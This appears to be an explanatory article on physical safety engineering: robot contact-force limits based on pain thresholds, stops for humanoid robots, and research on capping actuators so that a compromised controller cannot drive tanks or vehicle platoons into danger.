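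The limits for safe contact used to be in a separate 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition copied them unchanged into an annex of Part 2. The specification may still become a standard in its own right, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* expects.

The 2025 edition also stopped calling robots collaborative and now uses the term only for applications, because buyers tended to assume that a cobot was safe however they used it. The same arm might be harmless carrying a sponge but dangerous carrying a knife.

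Part 2 allows a moving robot to touch a person if the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays within set limits, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), which describes the final draft. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the contact is quasi-static or transient. Quasi-static contact is slow and sustained, as when an arm presses a hand against a table. Transient contact is a blow that lasts less than half a second. The body tolerates a brief load better, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones.

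Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions and sets out a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. ANSI, the US standards institute, also lists new cybersecurity requirements among the changes.

### How hard can a robot press before it hurts?

Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz experiment that ended in 2014 and was funded by the German accident insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on each person's body with steadily increasing force, while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. The subjects pressed a button when it began to hurt, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

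The results varied a great deal between people and between parts of the body:

| Place | Median force at which pain began | Middle 80 percent of people | Median peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 15 N | 9 to 26 N | 66 N/cm² |
| Pad of the index finger | 58 N | 35 to 102 N | 185 N/cm² |

One newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so half of the subjects felt pain when the probe pressed on the jaw with the weight of a 1.5 kg bag or less. Men and metal workers had higher pain thresholds than other people, and age made little difference.

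The researchers counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, all on the pelvis or legs of ten people. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for pressing and clamping healthy people, but that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

Each limit is a single value chosen from a wide range of pain thresholds. According to DGUV (2024), it is the 75th percentile, the level at which about three quarters of the subjects would already have reported pain. A robot that stays just within the limit can therefore hurt most people, although it probably won't injure them.

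The study did not supply every limit in ISO/TS 15066. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute for factory automation, called most of the limits provisional because no complete set of verified limits existed when the committee published the specification. The 2025 edition of the main standard copied the limits unchanged, including the provisional ones.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

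A robot needs to know how fast it may move before it hits anybody. ISO/TS 15066 works this out by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh at the point of contact. The formula is:

speed limit = *F* / √(*μk*)

- *F* is the highest permitted force, in newtons.
- *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body, meaning the force needed to compress it by one metre if it kept behaving like a spring.
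- *μ* is the effective mass of the collision, in kilograms. It combines the robot's effective mass, *m*<sub>R</sub>, with that of the body part, *m*<sub>H</sub>, through the equation 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>R</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>H</sub>.

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from the conservation of momentum and energy. When the robot makes contact at speed *v*, the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the person starts to move. The force is greatest when both are moving at the same speed. By then, the compressed flesh has stored ½*μv*² of their combined kinetic energy. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting these energies equal and solving for *v* gives the speed limit. Whether the robot then bounces off doesn't affect the limit, because the force has already peaked.

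For a brief blow to the chest, the standard's values are a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N per metre) and an effective body mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, *μ* is about 10.9 kg, √(10.9 × 25,000) is about 522, and the speed limit is 280/522, or about 0.54 metres per second. At that speed the chest would compress by about 11 millimetres and absorb 1.6 joules, the energy of a 1 kg bag dropped from 16 centimetres.

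The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries. An arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 15 kg. The table shows how the limit for the chest changes in other cases.

| Case | Robot's effective mass | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light arm | 5 kg | 280 N | 0.84 m/s |
| Arm with a 2 kg load | 15 kg | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
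| Same arm with a 12 kg load | 25 kg | 280 N | 0.45 m/s |
| Extremely heavy robot | far above 40 kg | 280 N | 0.28 m/s |
| Arm with a 2 kg load, person's back against a wall | 15 kg | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |

The last row uses the lower limit for sustained contact and assumes that the person cannot recoil, so the chest absorbs all of the robot's kinetic energy. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation wherever a robot could trap somebody. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit in such cases but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged, which would give a speed limit of 0.27 metres per second in the last row.

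When a robot hits a body part, the part's effective mass can differ greatly from its weight. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For a thigh, the standard uses 75 kg, the weight of a whole person, because someone who is standing can't easily pull a leg away.

A robot must move more slowly where it could hit a stiffer part of the body. For a body part with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre and a force limit of 280 N, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives speed limits of 0.26 metres per second for the UR10e, a common arm, and 0.32 for the lighter KUKA iiwa.

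### What enforces the limits?

Some of the protection comes from how the robot is built. A lighter arm has less energy at a given speed. Soft padding acts as a second spring in front of the flesh. Padding as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness, which raises the speed limit by about 40 percent. A weak motor limits how hard the arm can keep pushing, whatever its program does.

Even a weak motor can push hard close to a joint because of leverage. If it produces 50 N at the end of a one-metre arm, it produces 250 N 20 centimetres from the joint, where the arm might pinch someone's fingers. A motor also has to be strong enough to lift the arm and its load, and in most useful robots a motor that strong can exceed the limits.

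Most force-limited robots rely on sensors and safety firmware. Each joint typically has two position sensors, and two processors compare their readings. The firmware calculates the arm's speed and estimates the force on it, for example by comparing the current the motor draws with the current it should need. If either is too high, or the processors' results differ, the robot stops.

As with the compressor's pressure switches, duplication does not help if a technician enters a wrong setting, such as 1 kg for a gripper that weighs 6 kg. Security researchers have also shown that intruders could alter the safety settings of some commercial robots. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid robots and found that most focused more on physical safety than on cybersecurity. Attackers could reprogram a force limit in firmware, as they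 did the safety computer in Saudi Arabia, but they could not increase the weight of a light arm over a network.

A robot that can detect collisions still needs to move slowly. In the chest example, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after contact. To reduce that peak, the robot would have to detect the collision, start braking and lose most of its speed within that time. The speed limit protects the person from the initial impact, and force detection mainly stops the robot from continuing to push.

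Researchers have proposed giving the robot's controller a fixed amount of energy instead, which they call a virtual energy tank. The controller drains the tank whenever it adds energy to the arm, and when the tank is empty it can add no more. Zanella and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned a task by trial and error while staying under such a limit. However, the tank exists only in software, and if its designer puts in enough energy for the robot to always finish its work, it may still hold enough to hurt someone.

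### Tools, traps and heavy loads

A force that is safe for a rounded arm can be far too high for a blade. The German Aerospace Center tested a KUKA iiwa holding tools such as a screwdriver, knife and needle against lamb tissue and artificial skin. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports that the tools went deep into the soft tissue when collision detection was switched off. The iiwa is a light robot designed to work near people, so the result is good evidence that choosing such an arm does not by itself make an application safe. The pressure limits should rule out such tools, but only if the designer checks the pressure at the tip as well as the total force.

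Clamping is dangerous because the person can't move away. Stopping the robot may not free them, since many arms lock their brakes when they lose power. The designer can leave enough space around the arm that it cannot trap anyone, or make sure a person can push it away by hand.

A heavy load reduces the safe speed, as the table shows. A gripper can also drop a metal part on someone's foot, and limiting the contact force does not prevent that.

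The standard's simple rule can also estimate the robot's mass as too high or too low. A robot arm feels heavier or lighter in a collision depending on its posture and the direction of the blow, much as a person can push harder with a straight arm than with a bent one. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule usually slowed the robot more than necessary but missed hazards in some postures.

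### What do the injury records show?

Nobody seems to have good figures on how often force-limited robots injure people. The trade publisher Leuze Verlag's *Collaborative robots* notes that no meaningful accident statistics exist for cobots alone, although German insurers consider the risk tolerable.

Injury figures from Ohio may make cobots look more dangerous than they are, because many of the robots involved were probably ordinary industrial machines. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 injury claims involving robots and classed 75.7 percent of them as collaborative. But they used that word for any job, such as welding or assembly, in which a person worked with a robot. They had only a description of one to three sentences for each claim, and most of the period came before ISO/TS 15066 appeared in 2016.

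The Ohio figures are more useful for describing robot injuries in general. About 85 percent of the claims involved at most a week off work. The robot had no power in 19 percent of them. A fifth came from strain, such as lifting parts into a machine, which a cap on the robot's force would not prevent. Claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed, but this is hard to confirm because they did not measure how many hours people worked near robots.

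Other records focus on worse accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the typical injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Neither count separates force-limited robots from other robots. A proper comparison would need injury rates per hour worked beside each kind.

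### Are the pain limits too strict or too loose?

The main argument that the limits are too strict is that they make robots slow. At 0.54 metres per second, an arm takes nearly two seconds to move a part one metre, and a company may decide that a faster robot behind a fence is a better investment. Many force-limiting methods also assume that a collision could happen at any moment, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. Some researchers let the robot move faster when people are far away, but it then has to detect people reliably.

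Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF have been hitting volunteers with robots to find better limits on contact. Demaitre (2016) reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* that the onset of pain did not seem a suitable threshold because it would restrict robots too much. People already tolerate minor knocks from each other and from furniture.

The standard bases its limits on pain partly because data on minor injuries are poor. Most figures on how much force or energy causes injury come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide more information about broken bones than about bruises. Pain normally begins before injury, so a limit based on pain should leave a safety margin.

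Critics can argue that the limits are too loose. The Mainz study tested healthy adults, so its results may not protect someone with fragile skin or brittle bones. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the study's pressure limits apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. According to the same paper, ISO/TS 15066 forbids contact beyond the onset of pain. That is hard to reconcile with a limit at which three quarters of the subjects would already have felt pain.

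The evidence is strongest for slow pressing on healthy people, where thousands of measurements produced only a few bruises. It is much weaker for sudden blows, because the standard sets those limits by multiplying the results for slow pressing by two or more. Later trials have measured blows directly, including one at a Korean university hospital described in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. Until a revision of the standard uses such results, the impact limits could be too strict for some parts of the body and too loose for others.

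### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An arm bolted to a bench usually stops safely when it loses power, but a robot on two legs may fall over. If a 60 kg humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, some 300 times the energy the chest may absorb in the example above. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but an emergency stop that cuts power could still do more harm than the movement it interrupts.

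Agility Robotics, a US company, ran into this problem with its humanoid Digit. According to Agility's *Built for the Real World*, an early version had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if it lost contact with that controller. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. The motors stay powered until Digit can stop without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The safety functions meet performance level d, roughly equivalent to SIL 2.

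A controlled stop needs working motors, sensors and software, so it cannot protect against every failure of those parts. Agility still kept each robot behind physical barriers. Tech Briefs (2025) reported that its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, told a conference in May 2025 that no humanoid could safely share a space with people, even without touching them.

On 15 September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. When the robot detects a person, it can move away, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible safe state because a robot close to the floor has little distance to fall.

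Agility's humanoid Digit 5 relies on keeping its distance from people rather than on making contact harmless. It has to recognise a person in time, using AI and cameras, and its safety control is software. A light arm is much closer to a purely physical safeguard such as a relief valve. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is without barriers. The article also describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people than similar wheeled robots.

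No international standard for these robots is in force yet. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, as ISO noted when it proposed a new one. Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a robot parts supplier that is helping to write it. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover homes or shops. A separate part, to follow later, will set rules for installing the robots.

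China has moved faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and that its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 by 2028. The first six mostly cover performance, but Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reported that they also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. By the contact formula, a 60 kg humanoid walking into someone's chest would exceed the force limit at any speed above about 0.36 metres per second. The recommended cap would still give the robot more time to stop and the person more time to step aside.

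## Can limits on actuators keep a system safe whatever the controller does?

Limits on actuators can keep some systems safe whatever the controller does. Engineers prove this by assuming a worst-case controller, which can send any commands the actuators can carry out, in any order. If even that controller cannot drive the system into a dangerous state, the system's safety does not depend on trusting the real one. Moon and Varshney's proof about software agents rests on the same assumption.

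*DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a valve that can let 470 litres of water a second into a tank. The tank is not secure if someone who takes over the valve can make it overflow. Fitting a smaller valve that lets in at most 330 litres a second makes the tank secure, provided no setting of that valve can make it overflow. This presumably requires an outlet that can carry away 330 litres a second.

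Earlier researchers mostly tested defences against a few standard attacks, such as adding a constant error to a sensor reading or replaying old commands. A defence that survives those might still fail against one that nobody tried. A cap on the actuator also works when the sensors are wrong. A smaller valve limits the flow even if every gauge gives false readings, whereas the check that kept the compressor's tank below 10 bar relied on a correct pressure reading.

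### The states a controller can reach

Engineers describe a system by a list of numbers called its state, such as the water levels in several tanks. In the simplest useful model, the state changes at each time step according to this equation:

*x*(*k*+1) = *Fx*(*k*) + *Gu*(*k*)

- *x*(*k*) is the state at step *k*, measured as the difference from normal operation, so zero means that everything is normal.
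- *u*(*k*) is the list of commands at that step, one for each actuator.
- *F* is a matrix (a grid of numbers) that describes how the state would change if the controller did nothing.
- *G* is a matrix that describes how the commands change the state.

Each actuator has a limit, *γ*, on the square of its command. If *γ* is 4, for example, the command can range from −2 to 2. The reachable set is every state the system can get to from zero, in any number of steps, using commands within these limits.

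Suppose *x*(*k*) is the height of the water in a tank after *k* minutes, in centimetres above its normal level. A tenth of the excess drains away each minute, and a pump can add or remove up to 1 centimetre a minute, so *x*(*k*+1) = 0.9*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*), with *u* between −1 and 1. The water rises fastest when the pump adds water at full power. Starting from the normal level, the excess then rises to 1 centimetre, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10 without passing it. If the rim is 8 centimetres above the normal level, the tank can overflow. A pump that adds at most 0.8 centimetres a minute could never make it overflow.

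### Drawing an ellipsoid around the reachable set

A system with several state variables and actuators is much harder to analyse, because a command to one actuator can add to or cancel the effect of another many steps later. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) treats calculating the exact set of reachable states as intractable, and instead encloses the set in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, or an ellipse if there are only two state variables). If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, because the ellipsoid may include states that the system can never reach.

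*Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* (Nguyen, Cortés and Kramer, 2026) calculates the exact boundary of the reachable states for non-oscillating systems with two state variables and one actuator. The system reaches that boundary only if the actuator always runs at one of its limits and switches between them at most once. According to the paper, this result does not extend to systems with more variables or actuators.

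Kafash and colleagues' Theorem 1 finds the smallest ellipsoid that their method can prove contains the reachable set. It uses a matrix *P* to turn each state into a single number, *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is zero in normal operation and grows as the state moves away from it. The theorem looks for a *P* such that the following is true for every possible state and command:

next *V* ≤ *a* × current *V* + (1 − *a*) × (*u*₁²/*γ*₁ + … + *u*<sub>m</sub>²/*γ*<sub>m</sub>)

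Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1, and *m* is the number of actuators. Each fraction in the last bracket is at most 1, because the square of each command is at most its limit. The bracket is therefore at most *m*, and the next *V* is at most a weighted average of the current *V* and *m*. So if the current *V* is at most *m*, the next one is too. The system starts with a *V* of zero, so it never leaves the ellipsoid in which *V* is at most *m*.

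For a given *a*, standard optimisation software can find the best *P* efficiently. The researchers tried many values of *a* and kept the smallest ellipsoid.

With *a* = 0.9 and *V* = *x*²/100, the inequality for the water tank becomes (0.9*x* + *u*)²/100 ≤ 0.9*x*²/100 + 0.1*u*². It always holds, because the right side minus the left side is (0.3*x* − 3*u*)²/100, which is never negative. *V* therefore never exceeds 1, and the water never rises more than 10 centimetres above normal. The method gives the exact answer for this tank, but for larger systems the ellipsoid usually includes some states the system cannot reach.

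### Choosing the loosest safe limits

Theorem 1 gives a way to calculate where the system can go under known actuator limits, and Theorem 2 gives a way to choose limits that keep it away from dangerous states. Limits of zero would normally keep it away from them but would make the actuators useless, so Theorem 2 gives the loosest limits that its method can prove safe.

The engineer describes each danger by a straight boundary, such as "the level in tank 2 is at least 20 centimetres" or "the two pressures add up to at least 15 bar". The software then searches for a *P* and a new set of limits together. The new limits must not exceed the actuators' physical limits, the inequality from Theorem 1 must still hold, and the ellipsoid may touch a danger boundary but not cross it. Among the limits that meet these conditions, the software chooses those with the smallest sum of 1/*γ*. This penalises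 tightening any one limit severely, since 1/*γ* becomes very large as *γ* approaches zero. Minimising this sum is only one definition of "loosest", and an engineer who cares more about one actuator than another might prefer a different one.

Kafash and colleagues demonstrated both theorems on an invented system with two state variables and two actuators. The first danger region contained all states where 0.1*x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 3. They later added a second danger region on another side.

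| Case | Limits on the squared commands | Largest commands |
|---|---|---|
| Original physical limits | 8 and 10 | 2.83 and 3.16 |
| Avoiding the first danger region | 7.54 and 5.14 | 2.75 and 2.27 |
| Avoiding the first region with equal limits | 5.9 and 5.9 | 2.43 and 2.43 |
| Avoiding both regions | 1.77 and 0.76 | 1.33 and 0.87 |

Avoiding the first region requires cutting the first actuator's strength by only 3 percent and the second's by 28 percent. Avoiding both regions requires cuts of 53 and 72 percent, so the size of the cuts depends heavily on how close the regions are and in which directions they lie.

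The researchers also simulated 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each with the equal limits, and the states they reached filled the ellipse well. A direct calculation from the published matrices suggests the method is slightly too strict. Adding up the most that each past command could contribute to 0.1*x*₁ + *x*₂ gives a maximum of about 3.2 with the original limits and 2.6 with limits of 7.54 and 5.14. The boundary is at 3, so the original limits were dangerous, but the new ones stop the system about an eighth short of it.

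### Three vehicles in a platoon

Kafash and colleagues then simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speeds so they can drive close together. Three vehicles travelled at 60 km/h, one metre apart. Each had an onboard controller that used radar or lidar to keep its distance, and a second controller that adjusted its acceleration using data sent by the other vehicles. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash could falsify the second controller's commands.

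At first, the second controller could command accelerations of up to about 1 metre per second squared (limits of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 on the squared acceleration of the three vehicles). Applying Theorem 2 reduced this to about 0.2 metres per second squared (squared limits of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03). In a simulated attack that began after 25 seconds, the two rear vehicles crashed under the original limits, while all three stayed apart under the new ones. However, the vehicles took longer to settle at the right speed and spacing with the new limits.

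This protection still depends on what the onboard controller does. That controller is part of *F*, so the proof assumes that it always works and that its radar readings are correct. A weaker engine or brake can't serve as the limit, because both controllers use the same ones. The second controller's commands have to be limited before they are added to the onboard controller's, probably by software in a real vehicle. The mathematics is the same whether the limit is in hardware or software, but an attacker may be able to change the software.

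### An attack that nobody would think to try

*DARIA*, by many of the same researchers, adds a search for attacks. Given a dangerous state, a computer looks for a sequence of commands within the limits that would drive the system into that state. If it finds one, the system is unsafe. If it doesn't, the system might still be unsafe, so *DARIA* also uses an ellipsoid to look for a proof of safety.

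The simulated platoon had four vehicles driving at 108 km/h, two metres apart. The attackers controlled the networked commands of the first and last vehicles and wanted to make the middle two crash.

With a limit of 4 metres per second squared, the obvious attack worked. The first vehicle braked hard, the last accelerated hard, and the middle two collided within 2 seconds. With a limit of 2.3, the same attack failed however long it continued, but the researchers used a computer to find another that worked. The last vehicle accelerated, braked and accelerated again, which sent a shock wave through the platoon and made the middle vehicles crash after 8 seconds. An engineer who tested only the obvious attack could have missed this danger. With a limit of 1.58, the researchers could prove that no sequence of commands would cause a crash.

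This example is the best argument for assuming a worst-case controller. The platoon was still unsafe after a large cut in the limits, and few people would have tried the attack that revealed this. The reachable set covers commands in every order, so the proof rules out such attacks even if nobody has thought of them.

Giraldo and colleagues also simulated a standard laboratory process in which two pumps fill four tanks, each 20 centimetres high. The upper tanks drain into the lower ones, so each pump affects three tanks. When the pumps could use their full range of 0 to 12 volts, adding a constant error to the commands made one tank overflow. A calculated attack made both lower tanks overflow while changing the commands as little as possible. Random commands and false sensor readings had little effect. They then restricted the first pump to within 1.48 volts of its normal setting and the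 second to within 1.65 volts. A computer search for attacks lasting up to 5,000 steps found none that caused an overflow.

### The model has to be right

Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that linear models like these are usually accurate only near a system's normal operating point. This limitation matters more during an attack than in ordinary use, because an attacker tries to push the system far from that point.

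The four tanks show how much the approximation can matter. In the linear model, the outflow from a tank rises in proportion to the extra height of the water. In a real tank it rises more slowly, roughly with the square root of the height. If both pumps stay at their new upper limits, the linear model predicts that the fullest tank will settle at about 19 centimetres, while the square-root formula gives about 19.9 centimetres. The tank still does not overflow, but the extra water fills nearly all the space that the linear model predicted would remain below the rim.

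Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice (2021), in *Sampling based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, extended the approach to a broad class of nonlinear systems. They divide the actuators into vulnerable ones, which an attacker may control, and secure ones, which stay under the owner's control. Their test requires that the secure actuators can stop the system from moving outwards at every point on the edge of the safe region, whatever command the attacker sends. It includes a margin for the largest expected error in the model.

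An edge has infinitely many points, so the researchers test a finite number and add a further margin to cover the gaps between them. If the test fails, they tighten the limit on the vulnerable actuators or shrink the region where the system may start, then try again.

In an invented example, two actuators could each initially push with a strength of up to 20. After checking 3,062 points, the method reduced the vulnerable actuator's limit to 7.5. Simulated attacks with strengths of 20 and 15 drove the system out of the safe region, while four kinds of attack with a strength of 7.5 did not.

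A margin for error can cover a pump that is slightly stronger than its label says, but someone has to decide how large the error could be. The margin would not cover rust in the compressor's tank, because the rust makes the list of dangerous states out of date.

### Systems that cannot be left alone

The water tank in the first example is safe with a small pump because its drain removes the excess. Without a drain, the pump would raise the level by up to 0.8 centimetres every minute until the tank overflowed, and a smaller pump would only delay the overflow. Similarly, the narrow inlet pipe on the workshop's compressor only slows the rise in pressure when nobody is using the air, but a compressor that stalls at 9 bar cannot raise the pressure any further.

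Limits on commands are even less useful for a system that is unstable without control. A humanoid robot that leans slightly keeps leaning further unless its motors correct it. Kafash and colleagues point out that the reachable set of such a system is unbounded. A bad controller can start a fall under any limit above zero, and a limit of zero would also prevent the corrections that keep the robot upright.

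In *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019) asked how much of an actuator's range an attacker must control to defeat the best possible defence. In their model, the attacker controls part of the range, and the defender must use the rest to keep the system within fixed bounds forever.

Suppose any deviation from normal grows by a factor of *ρ* at each step when nobody acts. If *ρ* is more than 1, no defence works once the attacker's share of the range exceeds 1/(1 + *ρ*). This threshold is about 48 percent if deviations grow by 10 percent a step, and a third if they double. A smaller share may be enough to defeat every defence, because the formula gives only a sufficient condition. The formula also assumes that the fastest-growing deviation does not oscillate.

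An attacker who has half the actuator range and can see the defender's commands can simply cancel each one. The system then behaves as if nobody were controlling it and, because it is unstable, becomes unsafe.

An unstable system can still be safe if the trusted controller has a sufficiently stronger actuator than the untrusted one. Garg and colleagues give an invented example of a system that is unstable without control, in which the secure actuator kept its full strength of 20 while the vulnerable one was limited to 7.5. The limit reduces how much equipment the owner has to trust, but the owner still has to trust the controller of the secure actuator.

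### What tighter limits cost

A limit also restricts a controller that is working properly. Giraldo and colleagues warn that systems with tighter limits may respond slowly, which could rule the method out where a fast response is essential.

A more serious problem is that the controller would be unable to switch off their first pump if a pipe burst. The pump normally runs at 8.6 volts, and the new limits keep it at about 7.1 or higher. These limits prevent an overflow under the conditions in the model, but the owner would want a separate emergency switch that still works when those conditions don't hold.

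The same conflict arises with brakes. In the four-vehicle platoon, the limit of 1.58 metres per second squared applies only to the networked commands. If a manufacturer applied it to the brakes themselves, a vehicle travelling at 108 km/h would need about 285 metres to stop, compared with about 113 metres at 4 metres per second squared. The vehicle would then be more likely to hit a child who ran into the road.

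*Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018), the first follow-up to the 2017 work, addresses this conflict by adding a second requirement to the search. The reachable set must include the states that operators need as well as exclude the dangerous ones. This rules out limits that keep a plant safe by preventing it from doing its job. Some systems may have no limits that satisfy both requirements.

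Limits that are too tight can make a system less able to withstand attacks. *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Actuation Limits on Cyber-Physical Systems* scored different limits on a simulated ship's autopilot by how well the ship withstood attacks and how well it performed otherwise. The tightest limits scored badly on both because they prevented manoeuvres the ship needed.

Engineers can also ask how much strength the good controller must keep. *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a system can reach a target by a set time when one of its inputs is out of control and the others have limited strength. In a simulation, a fighter jet reached its target state despite uncontrolled movements of its canard, a small wing near the nose. Nguyen and colleagues use reachable sets to make sure an aircraft design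 can carry out the manoeuvres its pilots will need. Both studies use much the same mathematics as Kafash and colleagues, but to keep the reachable set large enough. A designer who caps an actuator should probably do both calculations.

### Alternatives to a fixed limit

A fixed limit restricts brief and sustained commands equally. In the water tank, a limit of 0.8 centimetres blocks both a single burst that adds 3 centimetres, which is harmless, and the addition of 1 centimetre every minute, which eventually makes the tank overflow.

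Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, proposed a filter between the controller and the actuators. The filter's output depends on recent commands as well as the current one, so it can weaken slow and fast changes by different amounts. The design method looks for a filter that keeps every state the plant can reach inside the safe region without changing the original commands by more than an agreed amount. The plant still has to be stable without control. The filter also has to be protected from the attacker, and it is a more complicated device to protect than a small valve.

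Another option is to add a trusted controller. *Plug-and-Play Secondary Control for Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks* (Lin, Chong and Murguia, 2022) keeps the main controller and adds a second one beside the plant, which uses only sensors and actuators that an attacker on the network cannot reach. The second controller counteracts disturbances, so an attacker needs stronger signals to do harm. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (2025) extends this to some nonlinear systems. A second controller could restrict the main one less than a tight limit would, but the protection again depends on a controller working.

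Giraldo and colleagues suggested tightening the limits only when the system detects an attack or gets close to danger. They acknowledged that this might turn a simple physical limit into software that attackers can target. The system would also have to detect the attack in time.

More recent work tries to limit fewer actuators. *Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (She, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the vehicles in a platoon whose actuators have the most influence and tightens the limits only on those. In simulations, this left the other vehicles freer to respond and still kept the platoon's vehicles apart. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) leaves the actuators alone. It searches versions of a controller that are equivalent in normal use for the one most resistant to attack, and tests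 the method on a simulation of the same four-tank process.

### Have engineers tested this on real equipment?

Almost all the published evidence comes from computer simulations. The platoons, the four tanks, the ship's autopilot and the fighter jet were all simulated, and several of the other examples were invented systems with two or three variables. A simulation can show that the calculations are consistent with the model, but not that the model describes a real plant.

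*Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* seems to come closest to real equipment. The researchers built a detailed formal model of a physical testbed widely used to study attacks on control systems. They found that an attacker who controlled a single actuator could make the original design unsafe. They then changed the control system and proved that no false commands to any one actuator could make it unsafe. The proof is about their model of the testbed, and it doesn't cover an attacker who controls two actuators at once.

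The 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes several ways to design actuator limits and warns that conservative limits can harm normal performance. One study it covers deals with attackers who use an actuator in ways that wear it out. This is a problem for any fixed limit, because the limit holds only while the actuator enforcing it stays in the condition the designer assumed.

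## How can permitted commands still cause harm?

The actuator limits described above cap the size of each command, but a small, ordinary command can still do damage if it comes at the wrong moment or has an effect that the model doesn't include.

Engineers can search for such commands with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Many older methods look for parts that might break. *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, explains that it rests on systems theory instead of reliability theory, so it also covers accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

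- **The controller does not give it when it is needed.** The spoilers that stayed down at Warsaw are an example.
- **The controller gives it when it is harmful.** At Illiopolis, opening the drain valve was routine after a batch and deadly during one.
- **The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** Closing a circuit breaker at the wrong moment can wreck a generator.
- **The controller stops too soon or continues too long.** An aircraft that stops braking early may run off the runway.

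The handbook calls this list provably complete. That claim is reasonable for any single command an engineer has written down, because the controller either gives the command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The list doesn't cover commands or effects that the engineer left out.

The handbook also requires engineers to state the situation in which each command is unsafe. Designers wouldn't include a command that was always unsafe, so a list of permitted commands omits important safety information if it doesn't describe these situations.

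### Aurora: switching at the wrong moment

In the Aurora test in March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton generator by operating the circuit breaker that connected it to the grid. A video obtained by CNN shows the generator shaking and smoking. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the researchers repeatedly opened the breaker and closed it when the generator was out of step with the grid. This put the machine under high mechanical stress and eventually damaged it.

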